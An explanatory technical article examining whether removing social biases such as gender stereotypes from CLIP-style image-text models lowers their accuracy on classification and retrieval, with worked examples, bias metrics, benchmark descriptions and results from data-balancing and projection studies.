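# Does debiasing CLIP-style image-text models cost accuracy? Evidence from few-shot classification, zero-shot classification and retrieval

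## What are CLIP-style models, and what does it mean to debias one?

A CLIP-style model is a machine-learning system that places images and texts in a shared space, so that a photograph of a dog lies near the words "a photo of a dog" and far from "a city at night". The name comes from CLIP, short for contrastive language-image pretraining, which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). People use these models to label images, to search photo collections by typing a phrase, and as components of larger systems.

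CLIP-style models are trained on hundreds of millions of web images and their accompanying text. This is far too much data to check by hand, and it contains social stereotypes that the models learn. For example, a search for a neutral phrase can return mostly faces of one gender. Debiasing means changing the model, or something around it, to weaken such associations. But the same model still has to recognise dogs, cars and street scenes, and a change that removes a stereotype may make it worse at that. Researchers therefore measure both bias and general quality, meaning accuracy and recall on benchmarks not designed to measure social bias.

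### Two encoders and one loss

A CLIP-style model consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the text encoder does the same for a sentence. Both embeddings have the same length, which is 512 numbers in the version known as ViT-B/16. That name describes the model's backbone, meaning the architecture and size of its image encoder. ViT-B/16 is a base-size "vision transformer" that cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Accuracy depends a good deal on the backbone. Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*, compared four CLIP models trained on the same data and found that accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, ranged from 59.1% with the weakest backbone to 74.1% with the strongest. Comparing a debiased model with an ordinary one is therefore fair only if both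 have the same backbone.

The model compares an image with a text by computing the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings viewed as arrows. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions, regardless of their lengths.

During training the model receives a batch of N image-caption pairs and computes the similarity of every image with every caption. Only N of those N² combinations are true pairs. Training adjusts both encoders so that true pairs score higher than the rest. Write s<sub>ij</sub> for the cosine similarity of image i and caption j, divided by a number τ called the temperature. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small and which Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, write out in full, then becomes:

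$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\ln\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}}}+\ln\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}}}\right]$$

The left-hand fraction is the model's probability for the right caption for image i, out of all captions in the batch. The right-hand fraction is its probability for the right image for caption i, out of all images in the batch. The logarithm turns a probability near one into a penalty near zero, and a small probability into a large penalty. The temperature τ, which the model learns during training, controls how much a small difference in similarity affects these probabilities. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.25 with the only other caption in the batch. At τ = 0.05, the right caption gets a probability of 73% and the penalty is 0.31. At τ = 0.01, the probability is 99.3% and the penalty is 0.007.

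No term in this formula refers to gender, age or race. Al Sahili and colleagues point out that the model never sees demographic labels, so it must learn stereotypes through the text. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, using a public collection of about 400 million image-text pairs from the web. They used automatic detectors and classifiers to label perceived gender and race in almost 200 million depictions of people across the whole collection, then counted how often each gender appears alongside particular terms. A linear fit on those counts predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and in the image generator Stable Diffusion. This is strong evidence that most of the bias comes from the data, but a linear fit cannot show that removing the co-occurrences would remove the bias.

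### Three ways to use the embeddings

In zero-shot classification, the model labels images without any labelled examples of the classes. Suppose the classes are cat, dog and horse. The user writes each name into a template ("a photo of a cat" and so on). The text encoder embeds the three sentences, the image encoder embeds the image, and the model predicts the class whose sentence embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image embedding. Accuracy is the share of test images the model labels correctly. It depends partly on how the sentences are worded. In one test, Berg and colleagues used the class names without a template, and accuracy fell significantly.

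Few-shot classification uses only k labelled examples per class. The experimenter keeps the image encoder's weights fixed and trains a small classifier, usually a linear one, on its embeddings of these images. A 10-shot test on ImageNet's 1,000 classes uses 10,000 labelled images. The test doesn't use the text encoder, so the score depends only on how well the image embeddings separate the classes. A model can score rather differently on zero-shot and few-shot tests. *CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a SigLIP model, a relative of CLIP with a different loss, reached 77.0% zero-shot and 70.7% 10-shot accuracy on ImageNet before any debiasing.

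In text-to-image retrieval, the model takes a caption and ranks every image in the test set by similarity to it. In image-to-text retrieval, it takes an image and ranks the captions. Recall@K is the share of queries with a correct match among the top K results, so if the right image is in the top five for 734 of 1,000 captions, Recall@5 is 73.4%. On COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, the SigLIP model had a Recall@5 of 73.4% for text-to-image retrieval and 86.0% for image-to-text. Much of this gap of 12.6 percentage points arises because each COCO image has about five captions and finding any one of them counts as a success, whereas each caption has only one correct image. Readers therefore need to know the direction to interpret a retrieval score.

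### What the bias looks like, and how to measure it

Berg and colleagues had CLIP rank a set of face portraits for the query "A photo of a smart person." The top of the ranking was heavily male, although nothing in a portrait shows whether its subject is smart.

Research on debiasing CLIP borrowed a measure of bias in search results, MaxSkew@K, from recruitment. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) introduced it for LinkedIn, where recruiters search for candidates. A group's skew is the natural logarithm of its share of the top K results divided by its target share. MaxSkew@K is the largest skew across the groups, and it is zero when every group has exactly its target share. Suppose the target is an equal split between men and women, and 700 of the top 1,000 results show men. The skew is ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.34 for men and ln(0.3/0.5)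 = −0.51 for women, so MaxSkew@1000 is 0.34.

MaxSkew uses only the skew of the most over-represented group, so it can understate another group's loss. In an example from Geyik and colleagues, men are 40% of the qualified candidates but only 20 of the top 100, half their proportional share. Their skew is ln(0.2/0.4) = −0.69 (the paper prints −0.3, the base-10 logarithm). The skew for women is ln(0.8/0.6) = 0.29, so MaxSkew is 0.29.

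In tests by Berg and colleagues, the ordinary ViT-B/16 model had an average gender MaxSkew@1000 of 0.233 over many neutral queries. With an equal split as the target, that corresponds to roughly 63 faces of one gender in every 100. The same model scored 0.034 on a different set of faces, or about 52 in 100, so a MaxSkew figure means little without the name of the dataset. Scores for different attributes are also hard to compare, because the maximum possible score depends on the number of groups. With equal targets, it is ln 2 = 0.69 for two groups and ln 7 = 1.95 for the seven race groups in the first dataset. The model's skew for race on that dataset was 0.549, which the paper describes as more than twice its gender bias, but as a fraction of the maximum it is slightly smaller (28% against 34%).

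Papers also use the name for different measures. Al Sahili and colleagues define "Max Skew" as a relative gap between two groups, without a logarithm. If the model attaches a crime-related label to 12% of one group and 8% of another, their Max Skew is 0.5. That number is not comparable to a MaxSkew@K from another paper.

Two further measures apply to both the training data and the model, so they can help trace a bias from one to the other. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues define representation bias as the largest gap between any group's overall share of the data and its target share. If the target is half men and half women and 80% of the images show men, the representation bias is 0.3. For the model, the average probability it assigns to each group replaces the group's share of the data. The researchers estimated this by giving CLIP the labels "man" and "woman" for 8,000 ImageNet images. Most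 of these images show no people, and a model without evidence should favour neither label.

Association bias is the difference between groups in how strongly the data or the model links them to a label such as an occupation. If 6% of the images of men and 2% of the images of women have the label "pilot", the association bias for that label is 0.04. The formal definition takes the largest such difference over all groups and labels, but the researchers report the average over all occupations in most of their CLIP experiments and the maximum for SigLIP. The size of the reported number therefore depends on which measure is used. A dataset can have no representation bias and still have strong association bias, for example if half the people in it are women but all the nurses are women and all the pilots are men.

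Some other measures give results that change with small differences in setup. Berg and colleagues tried the Word Embedding Association Test, which adapts a psychological test of implicit attitudes to word embeddings. Its sign flipped between two face datasets and after small changes in the wording of the prompts. They also repeated an audit in which OpenAI researchers had CLIP label portraits using a set of demographic, crime-related and non-human categories. In the original audit, CLIP assigned crime-related labels to 16.4% of Black faces and 24.9% of White faces, compared with 3.0% and 26.9% in the repeat. Berg and colleagues could not copy the audit exactly because its description left out details such as whether it used a prompt template. The difference between the two sets of results is as large as the effects that many debiasing papers report.

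### Which associations should go

A debiased model should still be able to recognize gender. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues note that making a model ignore gender entirely would be the simplest way to remove a bias, but would leave it unable to tell "father" from "mother" in a caption. A model should associate "mother" with women, but most of this research takes the view that it should not do the same with "nurse", even though most nurses in many countries are women and a model that reflects this is in a sense accurate.

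Statistics cannot determine which associations count as bias. Berg and colleagues explicitly assume that some queries, such as "a good person", are neutral, so their results should not depend on a protected attribute (a characteristic like perceived gender, age or race). They accept other associations as legitimate, for instance that results for "19th century dockworker" should show mostly men. The target share for each group is also a choice, and Geyik and colleagues mention that it may come from a baseline population, a legal mandate or a voluntary commitment. "Zero bias" therefore always means zero relative to a chosen set of neutral queries and chosen target shares.

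The group labels are also uncertain, since they mostly reflect how a person looks to an annotator. Girrbach and colleagues had two people label race or ethnicity in 648 images. The two agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa of 0.654, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement), and the automatic classifier's labels matched theirs about as well as their labels matched each other.

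### The benchmarks

Four datasets recur as tests of general quality:

- ImageNet is the standard test of object classification, and Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe the yearly contest around it. It has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images, by the count in *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026). The labels of the test images are not public, so papers usually give accuracy on the validation images.
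- CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of very small pictures. It is quick to run, and Berg and colleagues used it to monitor quality during training for that reason.
- COCO consists of everyday scenes with captions, and serves for retrieval. More than 40% of its images show people, according to Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, whereas ImageNet has few.
- Flickr30K consists of captioned photographs from the website Flickr. Retrieval tests commonly use 1,000 of them. It is the easier of the two retrieval sets: the SigLIP model had a text-to-image Recall@5 of 94.3% there, against 73.4% on COCO.

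For bias, researchers turn to pictures of people with demographic labels:

- FairFace is the most common choice. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019), in *FairFace*, collected 108,501 faces from Flickr images, with an emphasis on balance across seven race groups, and labelled race, gender and age. The labels came from crowd workers, with a model and a manual check to catch errors, as the survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) explains. Two papers above misdescribe the dataset: Berg and colleagues call the faces computer-generated, and Al Sahili and colleagues call the race labels self-identified.
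- UTKFace comes from work on simulating how faces age, by Zhang, Song and Qi (2017), in *Age Progression/Regression by Conditional Adversarial Autoencoder*. It has over 20,000 faces between 0 and 116 years old, with labels for age, ethnicity and gender, according to *Controllable Face Aging* (2019).
- FACET shows people in ordinary scenes. Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues (2023), in *FACET*, hired trained annotators to label 50,000 people in 32,000 images with one of 52 classes, such as guitarist or hairdresser, and with perceived gender presentation, age group and skin tone. They left out race on purpose, and they forbid the use of the labels for training.
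- CelebA dates from *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014). It holds about 200,000 pictures of 10,000 people with 40 yes-or-no attributes each, according to *A Jointly Learned Deep Architecture for Facial Attribute Analysis and Face Detection* (2017). Some of the attributes are matters of taste, and Gustafson and colleagues object to "attractive" and "chubby" in particular.

The datasets used to measure bias have little content in common with those used to measure accuracy. Close-up photos of faces can show whether a search for "smart" tends to return images of men, but not whether the model can still tell a van from a lorry. To find out how debiasing affects accuracy, researchers have to run both kinds of test on the same model.

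### Where one can intervene

Debiasing can start as early as the training data. Data balancing reweights or subsamples the image-text pairs before training, so that each group has its intended share and is no longer correlated with particular occupations. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues' algorithm for this keeps about 90% of the pairs. Data balancing requires the original data and enough computing power to train on it, and most users of a CLIP-style model have neither. They can instead use post-hoc debiasing, which starts from a model that someone else has already trained.

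Post-hoc methods can train some of the encoders' layers further, or keep the encoders fixed and edit the embeddings, for example by deleting the numbers that carry the most information about gender. They can also change the prompts. Berg and colleagues added a few learned tokens (the units in which a text encoder reads its input) to the start of each query, which changes the text embedding but not the image embeddings.

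Another approach leaves the model unchanged and reorders its results. The simplest algorithm of Geyik and colleagues fills the list from the top. At each position, it checks whether some group is about to fall below its minimum share. If so, it takes the highest-scoring candidate from that group. Otherwise, it takes the highest-scoring candidate from any group still under its maximum. When LinkedIn tried their re-ranking approach on live searches, the number of searches with representative results rose nearly threefold, with no statistically significant change in the company's business metrics. Reordering needs a group label for every candidate, which LinkedIn can draw on but an ordinary photo collection lacks. It also leaves the embeddings unchanged, so any stereotype in them remains when the model is used for other tasks, and the model's accuracy at classifying images does not change.

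## Why would removing a stereotype change accuracy on other tasks?

Unlike reordering, other debiasing methods change the embeddings or the data used to train them, which can affect accuracy in four ways. Gender, age and race are mixed up with other content in the embeddings, so deleting them deletes some of that content too. An edit that treats images and texts differently makes their embeddings align less well. Some captions and classes are about gender, and the model can't reliably match them to images without that information. Finally, balancing the training data changes how many people appear in it, which affects what the model learns.

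### A deletion worked by hand

One of the simplest edits is an orthogonal projection, which deletes the part of an embedding that lies along chosen directions and keeps the rest. *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (2023) applies it to text embeddings. The user writes prompts that name the attribute, such as "a photo of a woman" and "a photo of a man", and puts their embeddings side by side as the columns of a matrix U. The projection matrix is then

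$$P = I - U(U^{\top}U)^{-1}U^{\top}$$

where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying a text embedding by P removes whatever part of it a combination of the columns of U could produce.

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but three are enough to see what happens. Suppose gender lies on the third axis and nothing else does, so that the projection just sets the third number to zero. The image shows a bride, and the model has to choose between two descriptions:

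- image v = (0.8, 0, 0.6)
- text A, "a bride" = (0.6, 0.529, 0.6)
- text B, "a wedding guest" = (0.8, 0.6, 0)

All three have length 1, so the cosine similarity is the sum of the products of matching numbers. For A it is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.529 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.84. For B it is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.64. The model correctly picks "a bride".

If we now delete the third axis and rescale each embedding to length 1, the image becomes (1, 0, 0), text A becomes (0.75, 0.661, 0) and text B stays the same. The image's similarity is then 0.75 to text A and 0.80 to text B, so the model labels the bride a wedding guest. The deletion removed only gender, but gender had contributed 0.36 of the image's original 0.84 similarity to text A, and without it text B fits slightly better.

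### Small margins decide which answers change

The bride caption's similarity to the image was 0.20 higher than the alternative's before the edit and 0.05 lower after it, a shift of 0.25. With an initial gap of more than 0.25, the same shift would not have changed the ranking. If the alternative had been "a fire engine" at (0, 1, 0), its similarity to the image would have been zero both before and after the edit, and "a bride" would have stayed well ahead. In general, if an edit changes every similarity by at most δ, two candidates can swap places only if the gap between them was at most 2δ.

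Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees*, proved an upper limit on δ as part of a method designed to keep the damage small. Let ℓ be 1 minus the cosine similarity between an embedding and its edited version. The similarity of an image and a text then changes by at most

$$\sqrt{2\,\ell_{\text{image}}} + \sqrt{2\,\ell_{\text{text}}}$$

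This is a worst case, and usually far too pessimistic. For the bride, it allows a change of 1.26, but the actual change was 0.09. It also gives little protection when the right caption scores only slightly higher than the best wrong one. If their similarities are 0.30 and 0.25, the formula rules out a swap only when every edited embedding has a cosine similarity of at least about 0.99992 with its original, which leaves almost no room for an edit. Lian and colleagues say that their guarantee concerns the geometry of the embeddings and does not directly protect scores such as Recall@K.

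Fine-grained classes should therefore be among the most affected. The descriptions of two similar terrier breeds have nearly the same similarity to a photo of either, so a small shift can change which one ranks higher, while confusing a terrier with a lorry would take a very large shift. Large retrieval pools should also be affected, because they contain more images that nearly match the caption, which leaves the correct image with a smaller lead.

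An experiment by Wang, Liu and Wang (2021), in *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?*, partly tests the prediction about pools. Their method, CLIP-clip, estimates how much each number in the image embedding reveals about gender, then deletes the most revealing ones from both image and text embeddings. They tested it on 5,000 COCO images, both as five separate pools of 1,000 and as a single pool, so the two sets of results differ only in pool size.

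| Text-to-image score | Loss in pools of 1,000 | Loss in the pool of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall@1 | 2.1 points (48.2% to 46.1%) | 1.4 points (28.7% to 27.3%) |
| Recall@5 | 2.7 points (77.9% to 75.2%) | 3.1 points (53.9% to 50.8%) |
| Recall@10 | 2.0 points (88.0% to 86.0%) | 2.7 points (64.7% to 62.0%) |

Measured in points, recall fell more in the large pool than in the small one at Recall@5 and Recall@10, but less at Recall@1. As a share of the starting score, it fell more in the large pool on all three, for example by 5.8% against 3.5% at Recall@5. That fits the prediction, but the differences are small and come from one method on one dataset. The argument about fine-grained classes is deduced from the geometry, and ImageNet's overall accuracy can't confirm it because that score averages over easy and hard distinctions.

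### Gender has no axis of its own

The worked example assumed that one axis held gender and nothing else. Berg and colleagues point out that no single number in CLIP's embedding is dedicated to gender, so deleting numbers always removes other information as well. The results of Wang and colleagues suggest that gender is spread across many numbers. Deleting 100 numbers, about a fifth of the embedding, reduced the share of men among the clearly gendered images in the top 10 only from about 63% to 60% (an even split would be 50%). If a handful of numbers had held most of the information about gender, this deletion should have reduced the share much more. Deleting 400 numbers reduced Recall@1 in the pools of 1,000 from 46.1% to 11.3%.

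The same pattern turns up in BERT, an older, text-only language model. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) reports that a classifier could still identify gender with high accuracy after the single most informative number was removed. It also finds that information about women is concentrated in fewer numbers than information about men.

A projection is more flexible than deleting individual numbers from an embedding, because it can remove a direction that combines all of them. CLIP has such a direction for gender. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trained a single-layer classifier on CLIP embeddings of CelebA faces, and it identified gender with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of about 0.99 out of 1. The paper then used a second network, which breaks an embedding down into recognisable concepts, to strengthen or weaken individual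 concepts. Strengthening "beard" pushed the classifier towards "male", "blonde" pushed it towards "female", and "glasses" pushed it slightly towards "male". Removing the direction this classifier relies on would probably also weaken the information in the embedding about beards, hair colour and glasses.

The choice of prompts can make the problem worse. Suppose the embedding of "a photo of a female doctor" is d + g and that of "a photo of a male doctor" is d − g, where d stands for everything about doctors and g for gender. A projection that removes both embeddings also removes every combination of them, including their sum, 2d, so it removes the information about doctors along with gender. Lian and colleagues criticize earlier projection methods for this and remove only the difference between the prompts, 2g. That difference is still only an estimate of the gender direction. *Debiasing Vision-Language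 Models via Biased Prompts* acknowledges that a few prompts may not describe an attribute fully, and adds a correction that uses pairs of prompts that should mean the same thing after the projection.

If the deleted direction encoded only gender, removing it should barely affect accuracy on ImageNet, which contains few people. In *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*, Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2024) applied the corrected projection to a ViT-B/16 model, and its ImageNet accuracy dropped from 68.3% to 65.1%. The much larger ViT-H/14 lost only 0.4 points. The 3.2-point loss is the clearest sign here that gender is entangled with other information, since most of the affected classes have nothing to do with gender.

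Whether a user loses accuracy this way depends on which queries they edit. *SANER* (Hirota, Chen and colleagues, 2024) left the projection out of its own ImageNet test because prompts like "a photo of a car" don't mention people. A user who applies the projection only to queries about people loses no accuracy in classifying cars.

Methods that train an edit can remove even more than a projection does. Berg and colleagues train theirs so that a second network can't predict a person's gender from the similarity scores. A model that gave every image the same score for every query would fully meet this goal, but it couldn't match images with captions. Such methods therefore need a second training objective that rewards correct matching. *BioPro* (2025), which learns a projection for image generation, similarly adds a term that stops the projection from stretching or collapsing the embedding space.

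### Images and texts can drift apart

CLIP's training pulls each image towards its caption, and editing either the image encoder or the text encoder can undo part of that alignment. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting loss of accuracy "over-debiasing" and attribute it to methods that edit only one encoder, or edit both without checking that the biases in the two correspond.

Removing the gender axis from the text embeddings alone lowers the scores of images with a large gender component, even when the rest of their content fits the query better. In the worked example, suppose a query has the embedding (1, 0, 0) after the projection, and the images keep their original embeddings. The bride at (0.8, 0, 0.6) scores 0.80, while a second image at (0.9, 0.436, 0), which has no gender component, scores 0.90 and ranks first. If the projection is applied to the images too, the bride becomes (1,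 0, 0) and ranks first with a score of 1.00.

In zero-shot classification, the model compares one image with many texts, so projecting and rescaling the image as well would multiply all its scores by the same factor and leave the ranking of the classes unchanged. Debiasing only the text therefore can't explain a loss of classification accuracy after an exact projection, although it may contribute after a corrected or learned one.

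Editing both sides in the same way is no guarantee either. CLIP-clip uses the image embeddings to choose which numbers to delete, then deletes the numbers in the same positions from the text embeddings. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the two encoders share biases, using association tests like the one described earlier for word embeddings. The image encoder significantly linked men with careers and women with family, while the text encoder's significant biases concerned race and the link between gender and science. The two encoders leaned in opposite directions on gender and science, but this is weak evidence because the image encoder's result was not statistically significant and Berg and colleagues had seen small changes in wording flip the sign of such a test.

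Zhang and colleagues tested this more directly by training their method without the step that aligns image and text biases before subtracting them. They did this separately for gender, age and race. Without alignment, ImageNet accuracy was 0.2 to 0.4 points lower. On Flickr30K, image-to-text Recall@5 was lower by 0.4 points for gender and 0.6 for race, and unchanged for age. Text-to-image Recall@5 fell by 0.9 points for gender but rose slightly for age and race. They describe this as a significant degradation, but the effects are small and not all of them are losses. Mismatch probably reduces performance somewhat, but these results don't support treating it as the main cause.

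### Some captions and classes need the attribute

After debiasing, the model no longer labelled the bride as a bride because gender is part of what distinguishes a bride from a guest, or a father from a mother. People are common in the images in COCO, which tests retrieval, but rare in ImageNet, which tests classification, so losing gender information should reduce accuracy mostly in retrieval.

Removing a gender stereotype can also make a model less responsive to gender stated in a prompt. Hirota and colleagues replaced the text encoder of Stable Diffusion, which is a CLIP encoder, with a version debiased by projection. They then asked for pictures of people in various occupations, stating the gender each time. The original model always produced the requested gender. The modified model did so for 79% of the prompts asking for men and only 58% of those asking for women. A request for "a female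 doctor" could produce a man, presumably because the word "female" had little effect and the generator defaulted to its usual picture of a doctor.

Lian and colleagues ran a similar test on the five prompts whose pictures matched the text worst, according to automatic scoring. Human annotators judged that 75.4% of the original model's pictures showed the right gender, compared with 53.4% after a projection.

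This drawback is avoidable in principle. Hirota and colleagues' method turns "A woman is eating salad" into "A person is eating salad" and trains a small network to place the neutral sentence equally close to the versions with "woman" and "man". A further training objective keeps the embeddings of the original captions close to where they were. With this method, Stable Diffusion again produced the requested gender every time.

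A benchmark can also miss a loss of accuracy. Wang and colleagues rewrote their test captions to be neutral before measuring recall, so "a man with a red helmet" became "a person with a red helmet". This makes sense for measuring bias, but it meant that no query depended on gender, so a model could lose the ability to distinguish men from women without that lowering its recall. The recall losses in the table above therefore leave out the accuracy users would lose when searching specifically for a man or a woman.

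### Balancing changes what the training data contains

Data balancing deletes nothing from the embeddings, but it can still affect accuracy by changing the mix of subjects the model trains on. For example, a set of 100 training images might include 60 with no people, 26 of men and 14 of women. The simplest way to equalise the numbers of men and women is to discard 12 images of men, which lowers the share of images showing people from 40% to 32% (28 of 88). Increasing the weight of the images of women until they match the men instead raises that share to about 46%.

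Alabdulmohsin and colleagues use this to explain why balancing tended to improve classification and worsen retrieval in their own models. A model trained on fewer images of people and more images of objects should get better at classifying ImageNet's objects and worse at matching captions about people. They tested the explanation by dropping images of people from the training data.

If this explanation is right, the loss of accuracy comes from how the data was balanced and has little to do with removing stereotypes. Balancing the groups while keeping the overall share of people in the data constant should avoid much of that loss, but it would also shrink the benefit to classification.

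### When accuracy has to fall, and when it doesn't

There is also a mathematical argument that fairness must cost accuracy. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a version for classifiers that answer yes or no. They assume demographic parity, which means that the classifier answers yes equally often for both groups. Let Δ be the difference between the groups in how often yes is the correct answer. The error rates of the two groups then satisfy

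$$\text{Err}_0 + \text{Err}_1 \ge \Delta$$

Suppose 60% of the men and 20% of the women in a photo collection wear ties. A perfect classifier would apply the label "tie" at those rates, but demographic parity requires the same rate p for both groups. A classifier that meets this requirement is wrong about at least |0.6 − p| of the men and |0.2 − p| of the women. The two error rates add up to at least 40%, so at least one group has an error rate of 20% or more.

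Average accuracy can hide much of this. If only 10% of the photos show women, and the classifier gets every man right but 40% of the women wrong, its overall error rate is just 4%.

The theorem gives a minimum error for any classifier, and that minimum depends entirely on Δ. If the correct answer is unrelated to the protected attribute, as when the model has to tell a van from a lorry, Δ and the minimum are both zero. A clumsy edit can still cause errors, and the losses on ImageNet's objects are mostly avoidable errors of this kind. The theorem also has little bearing on a query like "a smart person", because a portrait has no correct answer to it.

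Other definitions of fairness don't conflict with accuracy in the same way. For a classifier that detects ties, equalized odds requires the same error rate for men and women who are wearing one, and the same error rate for men and women who aren't. A perfect classifier meets this condition even if ties are three times as common among men. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) makes the same point about accuracy parity, which only requires the overall error rate to be equal across groups.

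Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti (2024), in *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them*, estimated the best accuracy achievable at each level of unfairness. They trained a classifier many times on the same labelled images, each time with a different penalty for depending on the protected attribute. They then compared more than 100 zero-shot CLIP models with the curve formed by these estimates. One test was to classify whether faces in CelebA had high cheekbones, with groups defined by sex and age. All of the models fell far short of the curve, so a better model could be both fairer and more accurate.

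The comparison is a little unfair to CLIP. The curve comes from classifiers trained on the task and scored on the same images, while the CLIP models had no labelled examples. Dehdashtian and colleagues also suspect that the web captions CLIP learned from rarely mention cheekbones. Still, the comparison shows that the theoretical limit isn't what holds these models back.

In a second test, on FairFace, the models had to identify a person's sex, with race as the protected attribute. The researchers found that a classifier could remove the unfairness without losing accuracy. Even so, the more accurate CLIP models tended to be less fair. These models differ in their training data and in many other ways, so the correlation doesn't mean that making one fairer would make it less accurate.

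## What does balancing the training data do to the three kinds of score?

Researchers can directly test whether balancing the data to make a model fairer changes its accuracy by training two otherwise identical models, one on the original data and one on balanced data. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained more than 150 models to study balancing and measured few-shot classification, zero-shot classification and retrieval. Balancing improved both kinds of classification on average but made retrieval worse, apparently because it left fewer people in the training data.

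### How M4 chooses the training data

The researchers named their algorithm M4, for Multi-Modal Moment Matching. It gives each image-text pair a weight q between 0 and 1, which sets the pair's chance of staying in the training data. The weights have to satisfy two conditions:

$$\Big|\mathbb{E}\big[q\,(s-\pi)\,y\big]\Big| \le \epsilon_D \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Big|\mathbb{E}\big[q\,(s-\pi)\big]\Big| \le \epsilon_R$$

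Here s is 1 if the pair shows a member of some group, such as women, and 0 otherwise, and π is the group's target share. The label y is 1 if the pair involves a particular occupation and 0 otherwise. E is the average over all pairs, and both ε are small tolerances. The condition on the right removes representation bias by giving the group its target share of the data. The condition on the left removes association bias by giving the group the same share within the occupation. M4 applies both conditions to every group and every occupation at once.

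Suppose 1,000 pairs each show one person, 600 men and 400 women, and the target is an equal split. Sixty of the men and 10 of the women are pilots. The factor s − π is +0.5 for each woman and −0.5 for each man. The average on the right is zero when women and men have equal total weight, and likewise for the average on the left with female and male pilots. One solution gives every woman a weight of 1, every male pilot 1/6 and every other man 0.72. On average, this leaves 400 women and 400 men, with 10 pilots in each group.

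Many sets of weights can meet the conditions, and M4 looks for the one closest to uniform. If the conditions conflict, M4 allows violations but adds a penalty for each. It processes one pair at a time, so it can handle billions. On the real data, M4 could meet the conditions while keeping 90% of the pairs. In a separate demonstration, it reduced the strongest correlation between gender and any occupation from 0.259 to 0.003.

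An image classifier and a search for word patterns in the captions each produce labels for gender and occupation. M4 balances these two sets of labels without merging them, because merging can hide a bias. For example, half the women and half the men in a dataset might be doctors, with the women's occupation visible only in the pictures and the men's only in the captions. The merged labels would look balanced, even though the pictures contain recognisable female doctors and no male ones.

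The researchers also made a version of the balanced data that removes the correlation between gender and about 40 "proxies", mostly objects that could link gender to a job indirectly. For example, a cockpit looks like other machinery, so if machines elsewhere in the data appear mostly with men, a model may still associate pilots with men after the pilots are balanced. A language model suggested the list of proxies, which includes briefcases because of their link to managers.

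As a check, the researchers applied M4 to an ordinary classifier that predicts high income from census-style records. It roughly halved the gap between men and women in how often the classifier predicted a high income, from 18.6 to 9.1 points, but raised the error rate from 14.5% to 15.6%. Some loss is expected here because high incomes are more common among the men in these records, so Zhao and Gordon's theorem applies.

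### The experiment

For the CLIP experiments, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues used English-language pairs from WebLI, Google's collection of web images and their texts. Each main run trained on 1 billion pairs, and a typical run took 1.3 days on 64 of Google's TPU chips. The balanced runs used some pairs twice to make up for the missing 10%.

The researchers varied the size of the encoders, the length of the embeddings and when in training the model received balanced data. They repeated each setup with three random seeds, which determine chance elements of training such as the starting weights. Most of the models used image patches of 32 by 32 pixels, and they checked the main findings on ViT-B/16, which uses smaller patches.

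Balancing reduced both representation bias and association bias. Adding the proxies further reduced representation bias in some models but made balancing less effective against association bias, probably because the extra conditions compete with the original ones.

Using balanced data for only the last 10% of training had a strong effect on representation bias. Association bias fell gradually as the share of training spent on balanced data grew, whether that data came first or last. The researchers therefore recommend balancing the data from the start.

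### Few-shot accuracy rose on seven of nine datasets

These are the 10-shot accuracies of the ViT-B/16 models, in per cent:

| Dataset | Original data | Balanced | Balanced with proxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (objects) | 50.4 ± 0.1 | 50.9 ± 0.1 | 51.1 ± 0.1 |
| Colorectal (tissue under a microscope) | 75.7 ± 0.8 | 74.9 ± 0.6 | 75.0 ± 0.6 |
| Cars (car models) | 77.5 ± 0.3 | 79.0 ± 0.1 | 78.7 ± 0.2 |
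| Birds (bird species) | 46.8 ± 0.6 | 47.6 ± 0.2 | 47.7 ± 0.1 |
| UC Merced (land use from the air) | 91.3 ± 0.1 | 92.2 ± 0.3 | 91.5 ± 0.3 |
| CIFAR-100 (very small pictures) | 57.8 ± 0.6 | 57.4 ± 0.9 | 57.2 ± 0.2 |
| DTD (textures) | 66.9 ± 0.1 | 67.4 ± 0.3 | 67.0 ± 0.2 |
| Caltech (objects) | 88.9 ± 0.1 | 89.2 ± 0.3 | 89.6 ± 0.1 |
| Pets (cat and dog breeds) | 71.9 ± 0.1 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 73.4 ± 0.2 |

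Accuracy rises by an average of 0.5 points over the nine datasets without proxies and 0.4 with them. It falls only on Colorectal and CIFAR-100, by 0.4 to 0.8 points, about as much as the ± figures for those datasets. The gain on ImageNet is no bigger than these losses, but it is more convincing because the results there vary by only about 0.1.

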